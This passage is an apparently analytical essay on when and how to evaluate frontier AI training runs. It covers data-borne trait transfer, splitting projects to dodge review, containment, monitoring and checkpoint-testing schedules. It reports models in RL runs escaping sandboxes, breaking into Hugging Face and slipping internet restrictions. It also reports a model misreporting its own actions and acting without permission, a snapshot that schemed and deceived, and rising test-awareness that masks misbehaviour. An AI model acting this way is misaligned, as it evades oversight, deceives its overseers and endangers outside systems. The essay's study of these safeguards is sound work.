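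Later work weakens this reassurance. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture of small open models. They counted a transfer when a student preferred the teacher's animal more than every control student did. Transfer occurred in 97% of runs when students shared the teacher's base model, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. It occurred in 19% of runs when the starting weights and the order of training data differed, with a median gain of 0.8 points, and in 14% of runs between two different architectures, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Training on numbers alone could therefore transfer a preference between unrelated models, but the effect was usually small. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different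 models, and an early set of tests showed no consistent advantage for a shared base.

Tang and colleagues also found that a model can be a good teacher but a poor student, or the reverse. In the experiments with probabilities, checkpoints from very early in training passed a preference to mature models but acquired almost nothing from them. Being unfinished therefore does not make a branch a safe source of data. The study was limited in that most of the models had only 160 million parameters and most of the traits were favourite animals. The largest transfers between different Pythia models also often came after training so long that it damaged the student's language.

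Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the weights and training a small addition to them. In their experiments the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in its training and in 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% before any training. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer while training all the weights of a small model, so the title is too strong. The sensitivity to prompts is harder to dismiss. It makes the effect a less dependable route for risk, but it also means that a test with the wrong prompt could miss a trait the student has.

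Tarn's update and security branch share a base model, and the experiments found the strongest transfer through sampled text between models that do. Deleting every mention of attacks from the 50,000 solutions is therefore weak protection. The small student has fresh weights and a different size, so hidden transfer from the assistant's text is possible but would probably be slight. The larger worry is what the student learns from the explicit content of that text. Nobody has measured either effect in a commercial training pipeline.

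### Splitting a project to avoid review

Builders of roads and power lines have argued over project boundaries for decades, because the law requires an environmental impact assessment before an authority permits a large project. The assessment is meant to prevent pollution at its source instead of counteracting it afterwards, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Environmental Impact Assessment* (2024). Full review usually begins at a threshold of size or effect, which gives builders a reason to split one project into parts that each fall below it. American lawyers call this segmentation.

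In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the effects of major actions. Under regulations from 1978, agencies had to consider "connected actions" together. Two actions were connected if one automatically triggered the other, if one could not go ahead without the other, or if both were interdependent parts of a larger action that justified them. The White House office responsible for the regulations withdrew them in 2025, but the courts had developed a similar test, *independent utility*, based on whether each part would have been worth carrying out without the other. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to a logging road in a national forest. The road had no purpose without the timber sales, and the timber could not be hauled out without the road, so the Forest Service had to assess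 them together.

Tarn's update and its reward model are connected in the same way as the road and the timber. The coding agent and the update are more like two highways that are each useful on their own, even if one was used to deliver materials for building the other.

The European Court of Justice has taken a broad view of what counts as one project. In case C-392/96, decided in 1999, Ireland had set size thresholds for activities such as peat extraction and forestry. The Court held that thresholds based on size alone exceeded Ireland's discretion, because many small projects could escape review although together they had significant effects. Case C-142/07 concerned Madrid's M-30 ring road. According to JASPERS (2016), an EU advisory programme for infrastructure, the city had divided the works into 15 sub-projects. Only one altered more than five kilometres of existing road, the regional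 threshold for requiring an assessment, though the whole scheme was far longer. In July 2008 the Court ruled that a city could not exempt an urban road scheme from assessment by splitting it. Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* notes that the ruling had little effect on the M-30 itself, which was almost complete.

The Court extended this reasoning across a border in 2009. According to a headnote in InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the Court required an assessment for a power line whose total length exceeded the threshold, even though most of the line lay in a neighbouring country and the national section was below the threshold.

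AI law already blocks the simplest kind of splitting. Tarn gains nothing by dividing its own post-training into 15 short runs, because both the EU and California add them up. Splitting between companies is harder to catch. Suppose one firm fine-tunes Tarn's model with 10²⁵ operations and sells the result to a second firm, which modifies it with another 10²⁵. Each firm has used 28% of Tarn's original compute, which is below the EU's one-third threshold for modifications by outsiders, but the total is 56%. If the Commission judged each modification by itself, neither firm would have to assess the result. A regulator that followed the M-30 ruling would add the two together, at least where the firms had planned the work jointly. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that companies may game the thresholds and definitions in classification schemes.

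American law has recently moved the other way. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned the federal Surface Transportation Board's approval of an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court held that the Board should also have examined related projects upstream and downstream of the line, such as the oil drilling that would supply its freight. The Supreme Court disagreed, 8–0, in May 2025. According to *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025), the ruling means that an agency need not analyse the effects of projects that are separate in time or space or outside its control. Courts must also give agencies substantial deference on such questions. *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, a commentary by the law firm Perkins Coie, links the result to an older rule that an agency need not study effects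 it has no authority to prevent.

The European and American rulings conflict less than they appear to. Madrid had split up its own plan, while the drilling in Utah belonged to other companies and the Board did not regulate it. A regulator could apply both rulings to AI. Tarn would have to assess its own linked work together, but a review of the assistant would not have to predict every model that customers might later train on its answers. Tarn could not use the narrow reading to justify ignoring the security branch, because it controls both the branch and the update. The argument for deference doesn't help Tarn much either, because American courts defer to a public agency's choice of scope, whereas an AI developer often chooses the scope of a review of itself.

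### Where the comparison with roads fails

The Madrid case depended on comparing the parts with the whole, which was possible because the 15 sub-projects belonged to one scheme and anyone could add up their lengths. But when Tarn began pre-training, it had not decided to make a small student model or an updated assistant, and it could still have dropped the coding agent. If a regulator had asked then for the full extent of the project, Tarn could only have guessed.

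AI developers can also reuse parts in a way that builders can't. A bridge carries one road at a time, but Tarn can copy its base model into ten products at once. If each product needs an assessment of everything behind it, evaluators will examine the base model ten times. A single assessment of the base model would avoid this repetition, but it would take place before anyone knows what tools the products will have. Abandoned work can also spread in a way that an abandoned road can't. Tarn's abandoned branch continued to affect new models after its training ended, because another team used its data.

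That reuse also changed the solutions' purpose, since Tarn made them to train a security tool and then used them to train a chat assistant. Environmental law partly addresses such changes. Where an authority grants consent in stages and some effects become identifiable only at a later stage, EU case law requires an assessment at that stage. But unlike a builder who changes a plan, Tarn's engineers don't have to return to an authority for permission before reusing old training data.

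For these reasons, no single boundary seems able both to limit a full assessment and to show where risk might have come from. The shared pre-training run is the best limit for the assessment, because it is easy to verify and hard to manipulate. To trace risk, a developer could keep a list of everything that entered from outside the line of descent or from a side branch, recording which models supplied data, scores or code, why Tarn made them, and whether anyone had found them dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for such an "AI bill of materials". A test of independent utility would then be useful mainly to check a developer's claim that two linked efforts are separate.

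A list would also help evaluators decide which experiments are worth running. If each of the 50,000 solutions is 2,000 tokens long, one training pass over them takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations on Tarn's model, or less than a thousandth of a percent of the original pre-training. So Tarn could feasibly train a second copy of the assistant on similar solutions from a model that never had the security training, and compare the two. The comparison would work only for traits that the evaluators thought to test, under prompts like those the assistant will receive in use.

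## What can be judged before and during a training run?

When Tarn abandoned its security tool on day 40, the tool could already exploit the holes it found. A reviewer who read the plan before day 1 could have asked whether the training tasks would reward working attacks and whether the machines could reach the internet. Reviewers can examine a planned run before there is a model to test, and a developer that cancels the run then has no weights to guard. Cancelling early is also cheap. Tarn's pre-training takes 10,000 chips about 84 days, or 20 million chip-hours. If the chips sat idle for two weeks while reviewers read the plan, the delay would cost about a sixth of that, roughly $10 million at $3 per chip-hour.

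Reinforcement learning (RL) adds a more immediate reason to start evaluating before release. During pre-training, a model only predicts the next token of stored text. An agent in an RL run executes commands, writes files and calls other software, often in thousands of copies at once, and training reinforces whatever behavior raises its score. If the easiest way to get a high score is to breach a security boundary, some copies may do so. The harm can happen months before a release, as in the Hugging Face incident.

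A review of pre-training is therefore mostly about the model that will exist at the end and who might steal it, while a review of an RL run also has to cover what the model does during the run.

### What a reviewer can know in advance

Planned compute is the easiest to judge, since Tarn has to book the chips. The data is harder because nobody can read 15 trillion tokens, but a reviewer can check where they came from and which filters Tarn applied, for instance whether it removed papers on making viruses more contagious. An RL run has fewer inputs to check, and a reviewer can learn more from them. Each training environment consists of a task, some tools and a grader that scores the result, so a reviewer can try to pass the task by cheating and see whether the grader gives a high score.

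Reviewers can also test containment before the run, using an existing model. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents the company wants to isolate them from. But a successful run produces a stronger model than the one used in the test. A good result before day 1 therefore becomes weaker evidence as training proceeds, and Tarn would have to repeat the test with newer checkpoints.

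Capability is the hardest thing to know in advance. Developers can forecast *loss* well, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls with compute C roughly as

L(C) = L₀ + a × C⁻ᵇ

where L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are constants that the developer fits to small pilot runs. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described an accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. For Tarn, that would mean pilots of up to 3.6 × 10²¹ operations. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, with good results on most of them. But on one reasoning task where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, GPT-4 reversed the trend.

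A steady fall in loss can hide a jump in what an agent can do. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It finishes the job with probability p¹⁰⁰. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 looks like a small improvement on a test of single steps, but it raises the success rate on the whole job from 0.6% to 37%.

Forecasts for the field as a whole have also missed jumps in capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

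A model's tendencies may be even less predictable. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after further training had made it worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what people want from it. The model was less honest about which actions it had taken and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

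A forecast is thus a poor basis for declaring a run harmless, but Tarn can still use it to decide which precautions to prepare. If the pilots leave a one-in-ten chance that the agent will be able to break into well-defended networks, Tarn can secure the cluster for that outcome before the run starts.

### Duties that begin before training

In the European Union, the two-week period for notifying the Commission can begin before training does. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the period starts when the model meets the compute threshold or the provider knows that it will. Recital 112 explains that large runs need planning and an advance allocation of computing power, so a provider can know before training ends that its model will meet the threshold. Tarn's run would pass 10²⁵ operations on about day 23, but the two weeks start on the day Tarn settles the plan.

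The notification must include the information showing that the model meets the threshold, but it is not an application for permission. The provider may add an argument that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission learns that a large run is coming, which helps it decide where to look, but it may learn little about how the developer will contain the model.

Executive Order 14110 briefly imposed a broader version in the United States, requiring companies to report ongoing or planned training runs above its threshold, the security measures around them, and the results of red-teaming. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover runs planned for the following six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Under other proposals, specialists independent of the developer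 would test for dangerous capabilities at several points in training, using a fixed share of the compute budget. They could order a pause, and the developer could appeal.

California's SB 1047 came closest to setting legal preconditions for training. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, and build the means to fully shut down both the training and any copies under the developer's control. The developer would not have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm until later, before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation.

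That order matches what a developer can know at each stage. An early draft would have exempted developers from most duties if they could determine before training that a model would not have hazardous capabilities. Few honest developers could have given that assurance about a frontier model. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he objected that it considered a model's size and cost instead of whether it was used in high-risk settings. This was partly a disagreement about the unit of evaluation, and his view has prevailed so far. SB 53, which he signed a year later, ties its transparency report to the deployment of a new frontier model.

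### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, though no law required them to. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared workloads one by one. It also halted RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as it announced on 18 August. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold while staff used smaller runs to study how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks that summer.

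The August announcement also shows that preparing late can delay compliance with a new standard. Eleven days after OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra's cyber capabilities, the company had still not moved a significant number of the model's workloads into environments that met the new standard.

OpenAI also changed how it monitors runs. It had previously monitored frontier RL training and internal deployments, but not every run in which a model used tools. Now, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. If a breach of a critical security boundary seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that monitoring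 uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If Tarn's agent run used 3 × 10²⁴ operations and two-thirds of them went into generating attempts, monitoring would add about 4 × 10²³ operations, or 13% of the run.

The new arrangement applied to a real incident on 20 September, when a model in an RL run found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within about 15 minutes and a researcher began investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to a Romanian news report, Playtech.ro's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile*. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

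Detection worked well here, but the decision to stop was slow. If the alert belonged to the highest-priority class, the August rule called for a pause after about 45 minutes unless the team could rule out a real breach.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Eight days after the incident, with training still paused, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls a "north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

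Without the word "continuing", OpenAI's rule would have applied only at the start of a run and missed every run already under way in September. As written, it would require Tarn to produce the document before day 1 of the agent's run and possibly again before resuming after a stop.

The proposal covers RL training only, leaving out internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. That report and thezvi's summary describe the main contents:

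- *Tasks and grading.* People and AI agents review the training data for tasks that reward cheating, and graders penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Automated graders don't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that earns reward for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions.
- *Alignment tests.* The developer runs worst-case stress tests and tracks how often the model recognises that it is in a test. Above a set level, the result blocks the run.
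- *Containment.* Red teams attack the sandboxes (sealed computing environments), the infrastructure that hosts them and every service the model could touch. They use checkpoints from frontier runs, after a safety analysis.
- *Monitoring and records.* A live system looks for misaligned actions and can pause a run automatically. The developer stores transcripts of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them.
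- *Operations and incidents.* Staff write down in advance how the run might go wrong and which risks remain, keep the ability to roll the model back, and investigate and disclose incidents.

Under another guideline, developers should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or scoring answers, so that they can undo its effects. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports this in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The guideline would have applied directly to Tarn's security branch. With a record of those uses, Tarn could at least find the 50,000 solutions in the update's training data.

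Under the process IT之家 describes, several senior managers review the document, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. The managers in charge of the run are responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. By contrast, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Giving each manager a veto makes it easier for one worried person to stop a run, but all of these managers work for the company that wants the model. thezvi would also include the board and ordinary technical staff.

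His more serious objection is that incidents should include any attempt by a model to break its limits, even one that a safeguard blocked or the model gave up for tactical reasons. Otherwise a developer with strong safeguards could record no incidents while its models became steadily more prone to try. He also doubts that the full list would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, though he considers it far better than existing practice.

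The deepest disagreement is over the burden of proof. Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, takes OpenAI's position to be that RL must go ahead and the company will try to minimise incidents. He thinks a developer should have to guarantee that its training will not interfere with other people's systems, however hard that guarantee is to give. Thezvi thinks some interference may be acceptable if the company can and does pay for all the damage, but not if the damage could be catastrophic. A run with a weak model and few tools might meet thezvi's looser standard. For a model that may be able to attack critical infrastructure, Heelan's standard is hard to argue with, since the people at risk have no say in the run.

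The proposal does not yet bind anyone. Even OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, applies its risk process only to models deployed externally and to internal cases where a model might circumvent oversight.

### After the restart

According to Singh's Reuters article, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, with no internet access during frontier training. Three weeks later, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had therefore restarted with weaknesses that outsiders could still find, although it is unclear from the report whether a model in training could have used them.

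The evidence on monitoring is more encouraging. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face (Business Today, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). A replay is an easier test than a new incident because the designers already knew what had gone wrong. The September case is better evidence of detection, but the weak point in that case was stopping.

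As IT之家 describes it, one of the September guidelines is that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Somebody responded within three minutes on 20 September, so that rule alone would have let the run continue. By November, OpenAI had systems that automatically halt the work when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. An automatic halt will sometimes stop a run over a false alarm, but restarting from a saved checkpoint usually loses only hours of work, which seems acceptable.

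Outside assessors have also gained some access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments concern models in training and internal use. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. One of the claims they will examine is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. They can use checkpoints, training data and records of changes to the training to check this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, praises the choice of assessors but says the access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The agreements don't appear to give the assessors a veto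 over a training run.

### Where the run is a poor unit

Most training runs would not justify a review this detailed. A Tarn pilot model with a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, would take 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, a 300,000th of the main run, and could do very little, so a compute threshold rightly excludes it. But a short RL experiment on Tarn's finished base model could use just as little compute while giving an agent with all the base model's abilities access to a networked machine. OpenAI's August monitoring rule handles this better because it covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at or above a certain capability, whatever the size of the run.

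It can also be unclear where one run ends and another begins. Suppose the coding agent's run crashes on day 35 and restarts from the day-30 checkpoint with a new set of tasks, and on day 60 Tarn merges the weights with those of a parallel branch. If every restart needs a new safety case, Tarn will have to write one even after a power fault, but if none does, Tarn can get approval for harmless tasks and swap in others later. It makes more sense to tie the case to the conditions it relies on, such as the tasks, the tools, the network access and the highest capability for which the containment is adequate. A crash alone changes none of these conditions, but new tasks or a merged branch may.

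Approving a training run also doesn't establish how models later trained from its weights will behave. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but hopes to do further RL runs on the same base model. A reviewer who had approved the base model's pre-training could not have known that Astra would mislead users about its actions, and would not know whether the next model trained from it will do the same.

Conditions differ most between training and public use. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment (Long, 2026, *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*). If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks for which the designer is responsible, and if it is too wide, the engineers have to answer for things they can't control. In a training run, the boundary can include the whole cluster, because the developer owns it. OpenAI relies mainly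 on sandboxing and monitoring at that stage, and more on alignment and system-level controls once a model has wider access. A safety case for Tarn's agent in training might therefore rest on the cluster having no internet connection, a premise that no longer holds once the first customer installs the agent on a server.

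## Which checkpoints should be tested, and when?

A sealed cluster stays sealed unless somebody opens it, but the agent inside it changes every day and may be able to do things on day 60 that it could not do on day 30. A test result therefore applies to the checkpoint that was tested, and anyone who applies it to other weights is assuming that it still holds. Testing every checkpoint would remove that assumption, but a thorough evaluation takes weeks of expert work, and developers rarely pause training for it.

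### Early, late and final weights

Testing an early checkpoint is most useful as a warning. If Tarn had tested its security tool on day 20 and seen the first working exploits, it could have stopped the run before day 40 or moved it to a more secure cluster. A clean result on day 20 would have been much less useful, because twenty more days of training were enough to change it. According to METR, Meta's policy is to run an initial set of evaluations on a first checkpoint and investigate further only if the model performs well enough on them.

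Late checkpoints resemble the product more closely and still leave some time before release. Only the final weights include every change, though, and a developer may have several candidates for them. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, as quoted by METR, mentions testing various candidates for a model version. That is sensible, but a developer who ships the candidate with the best safety score will tend to overestimate its safety. Suppose Tarn has five candidates that all misbehave 5% of the time, and it tests each one in 200 scenarios. By chance, the best of the five will on average appear to misbehave only about 3.2% of the time. Tarn can correct for this by retesting that candidate on new scenarios.

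Evaluators also ask for checkpoints that never went through refusal training, which developers call "helpful-only". One reason is the risk of theft. Another is that a refusal can hide an ability that users could still reach with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round refusals. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, calls for a version that almost never refuses requests in the danger areas the framework tracks, even if that means making a separate variant. Under the framework, the result of any single round of elicitation counts as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model.

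A helpful-only variant shares most of its training with the product, so if it can't write a working exploit after serious effort, the shipped agent probably can't either. But testing the variant reveals little about whether the shipped agent will deceive its users or exceed its instructions, because Tarn left out some of the training meant to shape that behaviour. Evaluators need to test for those tendencies on the weights that customers will get.

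### From compute multiples to judgement

The first company frameworks set testing intervals by *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, each operation counts as two. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from late 2023, committed the company to evaluating frontier models at every doubling of effective compute during a training run, as quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set the interval at a fourfold increase or three months. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

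Spacing tests at equal multiples of compute suits pre-training. In the loss formula given earlier, each doubling of compute shrinks the removable part of the loss by the same proportion, so these tests fall at roughly equal steps of improvement. With an illustrative exponent b of 0.05, each doubling shrinks the removable loss by about 3.4%. The first version of Anthropic's policy also specified a sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and the danger threshold. With tests at every fourfold increase in compute, that left a margin of 1.5 times at the next test.

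The same calculation works badly for reinforcement learning. Tarn's agent run adds only 8% to total training compute, so a rule that counts from the start of pre-training would require no tests during the run. Tarn might estimate a much larger increase in effective compute if the agent now scores as well as a model with far more pre-training. But Tarn would need test results to make the estimate it was supposed to use to decide when to test.

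The second version of Anthropic's scaling policy, of October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. According to the policy text that METR quotes, Anthropic counted months because it had no metric for the effect of such improvements. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company doubled the period from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of more comprehensive ones and better methods. That is a fair reason, although Tarn's 90-day run would fit twice into the longer period.

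The versions in force in 2026 have dropped the multiples:

- *Anthropic.* Version 3.4, effective from July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months. The company also has to analyse an individual model when it publicly deploys one that is significantly more capable than those it has analysed before, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These are deadlines for reports. They don't fix how often Anthropic tests a model in training.
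- *OpenAI.* The second *Preparedness Framework*, of April 2025, covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold. Where forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, OpenAI selects "an appropriate checkpoint during development", in the wording that METR reproduces. OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach in May.
- *Google DeepMind.* Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, the company conducts a full capability assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. For later versions, it checks various checkpoints at the end of a post-training run for material changes in capability, measured against the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. It also sets "alert thresholds" below the danger level, which should give warning if a model might reach that level before the next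 full assessment.

OpenAI has justified more frequent automated testing by pointing out that models now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run. In August 2026 it began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but its announcement did not specify how often this evidence must be gathered. Its document on compliance with Californian and European law is even looser, stating only that risk assessment "may take place" during development.

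Some other developers set a schedule. METR found in December 2025 that Microsoft assessed leading indicators during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment, then at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean company, aimed to run evaluations every quarter, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, instead made its commitment depend on a benchmark score. If a model solved more than half the problems on a public programming benchmark at the end of a training run, the company would add a full system of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before substantial further development.

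Outsiders can check a numerical testing rule more easily than a judgement. Anyone with the training records could tell whether a company had tested at each doubling of compute, but a company that promises tests at "appropriate" moments can defend almost any schedule. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve company frameworks and found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They argue that observers can't easily tell adaptation from backsliding unless a company publishes a log of changes with its reasons. Anthropic did publish a log with its reason for lengthening its testing interval from three months to six. Dropping the compute multiples was defensible because they had become nearly useless for RL, but the companies could have replaced them with a rule that was equally easy to check,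 such as a fixed number of days of RL training between tests.

### Trigger points in the EU Code

The European Union's voluntary code of practice combines frequent, lighter tests with occasional thorough ones. Developers who sign it can use it to demonstrate that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Its safety rules are in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Under Measure 1.2, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or the tools and permissions a model has. Several of these can change while the weights stay the same.

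A lighter evaluation need not meet the standards for rigour, elicitation and staffing that the Code sets for a full one. It is meant to show whether the signatory needs to investigate further. Depending on the results and any incidents, the signatory broadens or deepens its assessment, or carries out the full process of identifying, analysing and deciding on each risk. Signatories must carry out the full process before the model goes on the market, and again if something materially undermines the earlier justification. They may reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

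The Code lets the developer choose its trigger points, but Measure 1.1 requires it to describe and justify them in its safety framework. Tarn could choose every tenth day of an RL run, or only the last day, but would have to persuade the EU's AI Office that the choice was sound. Tarn must also estimate in the framework when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. If the estimated date falls in the middle of a run, Tarn has good reason to test more often around that time.

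A first-time signatory can also settle its trigger points rather late. It has two weeks to notify the Commission about the model and must confirm its framework within four weeks of that notification. If Tarn began its 84-day pre-training run on the day it settled the plan and used both periods in full, it could confirm the framework on day 42, halfway through the run.

### Working out the dates

If Tarn's 90-day RL run uses the same amount of compute each day and the count starts at zero on the first day, a rule of one test per doubling of compute puts the last two tests on days 45 and 90. A rule of one test per fourfold increase puts them on days 22.5 and 90, and one test per sixfold increase puts them on days 15 and 90.

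The evaluators then need time to do the work. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days, or four weeks without public holidays, appropriate for most risks and methods in a full evaluation.

| Test after every | Last test before day 90 | Result arrives | RL compute added since the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | Day 45 | Day 73 | 62% |
| Fourfold increase | Day 22.5 | About day 50 | 124% |
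| Sixfold increase | Day 15 | Day 43 | 187% |

Under every rule, the result for the finished agent arrives on day 118. If Tarn wants to release on day 90, the latest full result it can have by then is for an agent with at most half the RL training of the one it releases.

These dates also assume that Tarn's methods stay the same during the run, so that effective compute grows in step with raw compute, that testing begins the day Tarn saves the checkpoint, and that the evaluators use the whole four weeks. Under the Code, that time is meant to cover designing and debugging the tests as well as running them, so a team that already has a working test could finish sooner. If Tarn doubled its chips on day 45, the run would reach half its compute on day 56 and the result would arrive on day 84.

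The abandoned security tool shows what testing at these intervals could miss. Suppose that on day 38 of a planned 90-day run, the tool first became able to exploit the holes it found. Under the fourfold rule, the next test would have been on day 90. Under the doubling rule, it would have been on day 45, but with a four-week evaluation Tarn would have learned the result on day 73, more than a month after the ability appeared. Tarn was able to stop the run on day 40 because it was also running quicker tests during training.

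Such tests can take little compute. Suppose an automated suite has 2,000 tasks, the agent tries each one ten times, and each attempt takes 50,000 tokens. The suite would then use a billion tokens, or about 8 × 10²⁰ operations on Tarn's model. Running it every week of the 90-day run would add about 0.35% to the run's compute, and running it every day would add about 2.4%. Compute is therefore a weak reason to test rarely. Testing is limited more by the shortage of people who can read the transcripts and recognise when a low score comes from a broken tool instead of a lack of ability.

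### Differences within one run

Frequent tests are worthwhile only if checkpoints of the same run differ in ways that matter for safety. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported a clear example of such a difference. During an experimental RL run, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

A rise in test recognition during training can distort every other behavioural test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it believes are real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2% of scenarios as tests, evaluators will observe misbehaviour in 9.8% of them. If it recognises 20.6%, they will observe misbehaviour in 7.9%. The later checkpoint looks a fifth safer, although its conduct in real use is the same. Real models are less consistent, and some may misbehave even when they recognise a test. But a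 falling rate of misbehaviour during a run is weak evidence of improvement unless evaluators also track recognition. OpenAI proposed a limit on recognition in September 2026. A single measurement on day 30 would provide little evidence of whether a model stays below that limit on day 90.

Behaviour can also improve between the checkpoint that outsiders test and the one that customers receive. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing the snapshot, even internally. Anthropic trained the model further to address the underlying problems, released a later version, and published Apollo's advice in the system card that accompanied the release. Anthropic was reasonably confident that the later version was no longer unusually deceptive, but acknowledged that it had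 not confirmed this on Apollo's tests.

The disclosure was commendable, but the evidence had a gap. Apollo's warning was about weights that Anthropic did not sell, and Anthropic itself provided the reassurance about the final version it sold. Repeating even some of Apollo's scenarios on that version would have narrowed the gap considerably.

Further training can also make a model's behavior worse, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, so the final checkpoint may behave worse than the one evaluators tested. Capabilities are a little more predictable. Developers train to increase them, so a capability result from an earlier checkpoint will usually be too low, while a result about tendencies may be wrong in either direction.

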